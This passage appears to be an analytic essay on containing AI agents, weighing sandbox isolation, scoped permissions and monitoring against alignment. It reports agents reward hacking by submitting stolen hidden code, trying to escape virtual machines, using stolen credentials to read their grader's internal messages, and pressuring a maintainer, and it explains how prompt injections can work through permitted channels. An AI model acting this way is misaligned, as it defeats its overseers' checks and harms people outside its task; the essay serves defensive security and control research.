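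Isolation only partly addresses reward hacking. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden copy and studying the outputs. It found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden copy's code, submitted that code as its own and received the reward. Better isolation would have blocked that shortcut, but it would not stop an agent from submitting a fake library that works only on the grader's tests.

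No mechanism in the table prevents an agent from persuading staff to open the boundary, because an employee with the power to open it can do so for a bad reason. A company can remove that power, as Anthropic did in the first version of Cowork, but then nobody can grant a sensible exception either.

People outside the company are easier to protect. Bhushan (2026) argues in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that the agents in AISI's July incident could do more than AISI meant to authorize. A closed network would have kept them from contacting the software maintainer they tried to pressure, however persuasive they were.

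### An offline code tester

Suppose a company uses an agent only to test its login code. The agent loop runs outside the sandbox, which has no network connection, holds no credentials and gets a fresh disk for each run. The harness accepts only a pass or a fail for each of 50 tests.

The job doesn't require anything these limits forbid. A careless user, a malicious package or an agent trying to escape can ruin one disposable workspace and produce a false report, but can't do much else unless the sandbox fails. The report can carry at most 50 bits, so leaking a 256-bit key would take at least six runs, and the sandbox shouldn't contain a key anyway.

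The company should also keep the correct answers off the computer that hosts the sandbox. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) describes an agent at the security startup Armadin that tried to break out of its virtual machine during a basic hacking exercise. The agent had reasoned that the flag might be on the system behind the exercise.

The main remaining danger is a false pass, which more isolation won't help prevent. The company would do better to improve the agent's habits and check its work, for example by rewarding it for reporting broken tests and having someone rerun a sample of the results. Protected planning would hamper the tester as much as it would the coding agent.

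### An office assistant with email

The assistant that summarizes the login project's email for Priya can't work offline. It has to read messages from strangers and send messages, so an attacker may be able to instruct it and receive data from it by email. A virtual machine would protect the developer's computer but not the mailbox.

The assistant therefore needs limits on what it may do with the access it has. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, gives the example of an agent whose access rules specified which booking function it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying each action to the person who requested it, the resource it affects and the conditions that apply. An agent that delegates work to another should pass on narrower permissions than its own.

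For Priya's summary, the rules could let the assistant read only the login project's messages and send one email to an address in the company directory. If the mailbox holds 10,000 messages and 40 belong to the project, a successful prompt injection could expose only those 40. The model would still be just as likely to follow the injected instructions.

Protected planning is much more useful here than in the code tester, because finding, summarizing and sending email is a predictable series of steps. The company could also require the user to approve any new recipient. If these requests are rare, the user may actually read them.

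The assistant's training matters more here than the tester's, because neither protected planning nor an address rule can keep a hostile email's false claims out of the summary. The company also shouldn't assume its layers fail independently. An attacker who knows about the address rule will write an injection that works through a permitted recipient, which makes the rule useless when the model is fooled.

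### Security practitioners and the neglected basics

Many security practitioners think the AI companies' main failure was neglecting basic precautions. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), Aviv Nahum, the head of Above Security, attributes the incidents to "preventable security mistakes" rather than "autonomous rebellion". Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* likewise argues that capable agents will keep pursuing their objectives unless their environment reliably constrains them.

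Alderson's *ai safety vs security* gives some of the best evidence for this view. In another group of OpenAI incidents, the allowlist included the whole domain of a large cloud storage service. The sandbox also failed to check whether an address under that domain belonged to the service. OpenAI had blocked one common type of upload request, apparently assuming this would keep agents from sending data out.

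Alderson also objects to treating a low failure rate as a solution. Engineers wouldn't consider a known database vulnerability fixed if the fix worked 99.99% of the time. Anthropic's Boris Cherny described prompt injection as largely solved in practice, citing a benchmark on which attackers beat the best model, Claude Opus 5, 2% of the time within 15 attempts. Alderson estimates that an attack would succeed about once in 500 attempts. If the attempts were independent, it would be about once in 740, but an attacker who can automate them can easily make that many.

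The usual reply is that basic precautions are necessary but may not be enough. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, so installing patches quickly wouldn't have been enough to stop them. Security firms have had trouble with their own agents too. The Axios article that quotes one practitioner on the "collective eye roll" at the labs' "fear-mongering" also describes an agent that got past a misconfigured firewall and began scanning other systems. *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security industry is now looking beyond traditional sandboxes.

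Calling the incidents preventable also doesn't show that the models behaved well. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 often continued its attack after writing that the target might be real. Alderson points out that the most important control, OpenAI's monitoring, worked on June 27. Staff let the test continue, so better software wouldn't have been enough.

### The case for investing in external limits first

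Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, take a position between the security and AI safety communities. They agree with practitioners that the incidents are primarily about security, but don't think old security methods will be enough for increasingly capable agents. They expect additional spending on control, their term for securing AI agents, to achieve more than additional spending on alignment.

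Their best evidence is that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI hadn't used them. They want more research on controlling capable agents, better tools based on existing research, and changes inside companies so that staff use those tools. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

The earlier calculation gives some support to this order of priorities. Training that halves the number of attempts would reduce the 500 breaches to 250, while closing enough holes that even the most capable agents succeed only 1 time in 100 would reduce them to 10. Closing holes is probably also cheaper than retraining a model when the holes are as obvious as an allowlist entry for an entire storage service.

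Kapoor and Narayanan also find it encouraging that the behavior became public while the agents were still bad at hiding what they did and far from causing serious harm. If dangerous behavior continues to appear gradually, companies will have time to improve their controls.

However, they admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity. Both admissions weaken their case, which depends on companies being careful and having enough time. Later failures may also be harder to notice than the early ones were.

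### Why alignment researchers expect the limits to fail

Critics of a control-first strategy mostly accept that external limits are useful now. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to an essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, says that control is most appropriate while AI is close to human ability, because it allows time to find something better. The paper also predicts that ordinary security practices will fail against much more capable systems.

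The reply borrows a joke from James Mickens, one of the designers of Guillotine, that a good password is enough against most attackers but nothing will save you from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Besides securing their computers, spy agencies try to make sure that their own staff aren't working for the enemy. AI Futures Project compares this to alignment.

Carlsmith explains in more detail why external limits might fail. An advanced AI could use strategies that people can't anticipate or recognize as they happen. Checking enough of its actions could take too many resources, and the checks could come too late. Securing the environment against a superintelligence would probably require help from other AIs with superhuman abilities, and people might not be able to trust those either. Carlsmith therefore expects that by then people will also need a mature science of controlling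 AI motives.

The best current evidence for this view is that agents well short of superintelligence have already found unknown flaws and escaped standard virtual machines. But the stronger prediction depends on how fast AI improves. AI Futures Project expects AI to begin a cycle of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years of its essay, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan reject such a rapid takeoff. If progress is slower, defenders could use each new generation of models to find and repair flaws before agents exploit them.

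The spy analogy also supports using both approaches, since intelligence agencies restrict what even vetted employees can see. A company can't rely on alignment alone, because nobody can yet verify a model's motives. In the earlier essay, Kapoor and Narayanan added that a model would need a lot of personal information to judge a user's intentions well. Giving it that information would violate the security principle of least privilege, which is to give software no more access than it needs.

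The two sides also disagree about persuasion, the threat that isolation addresses least. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. If AI Futures Project is right, requiring several employees to approve an exception could become much less effective.

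### Green's account of the evidence

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, describes his essay as mostly an attempt to referee other people's arguments. His account of OpenAI's incident contains evidence for both sides. Practitioners can cite the missed warnings and the unpatched kernel, and alignment researchers can cite the agents' resourcefulness. The agents used stolen credentials to search Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information about their own test and its grader.

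Green notes similar incidents at Anthropic and a case in which Google got its Gemini model to attack websites. He warns that the known cases may be only "the tip of the iceberg", because outside investigators keep finding traces of agent activity. One company's carelessness therefore doesn't fully explain the incidents, though several companies could have made similar mistakes.

Even the September escape from OpenAI's repaired environment doesn't settle the dispute. Practitioners can argue that filtering name lookups is a known precaution, while alignment researchers can argue that a capable agent found another gap. An escape from an environment that had passed an independent review of all known precautions would be much stronger evidence that external limits are failing. A long record without breaches would be good evidence that they work, but only if capable agents had been trying to get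 out.
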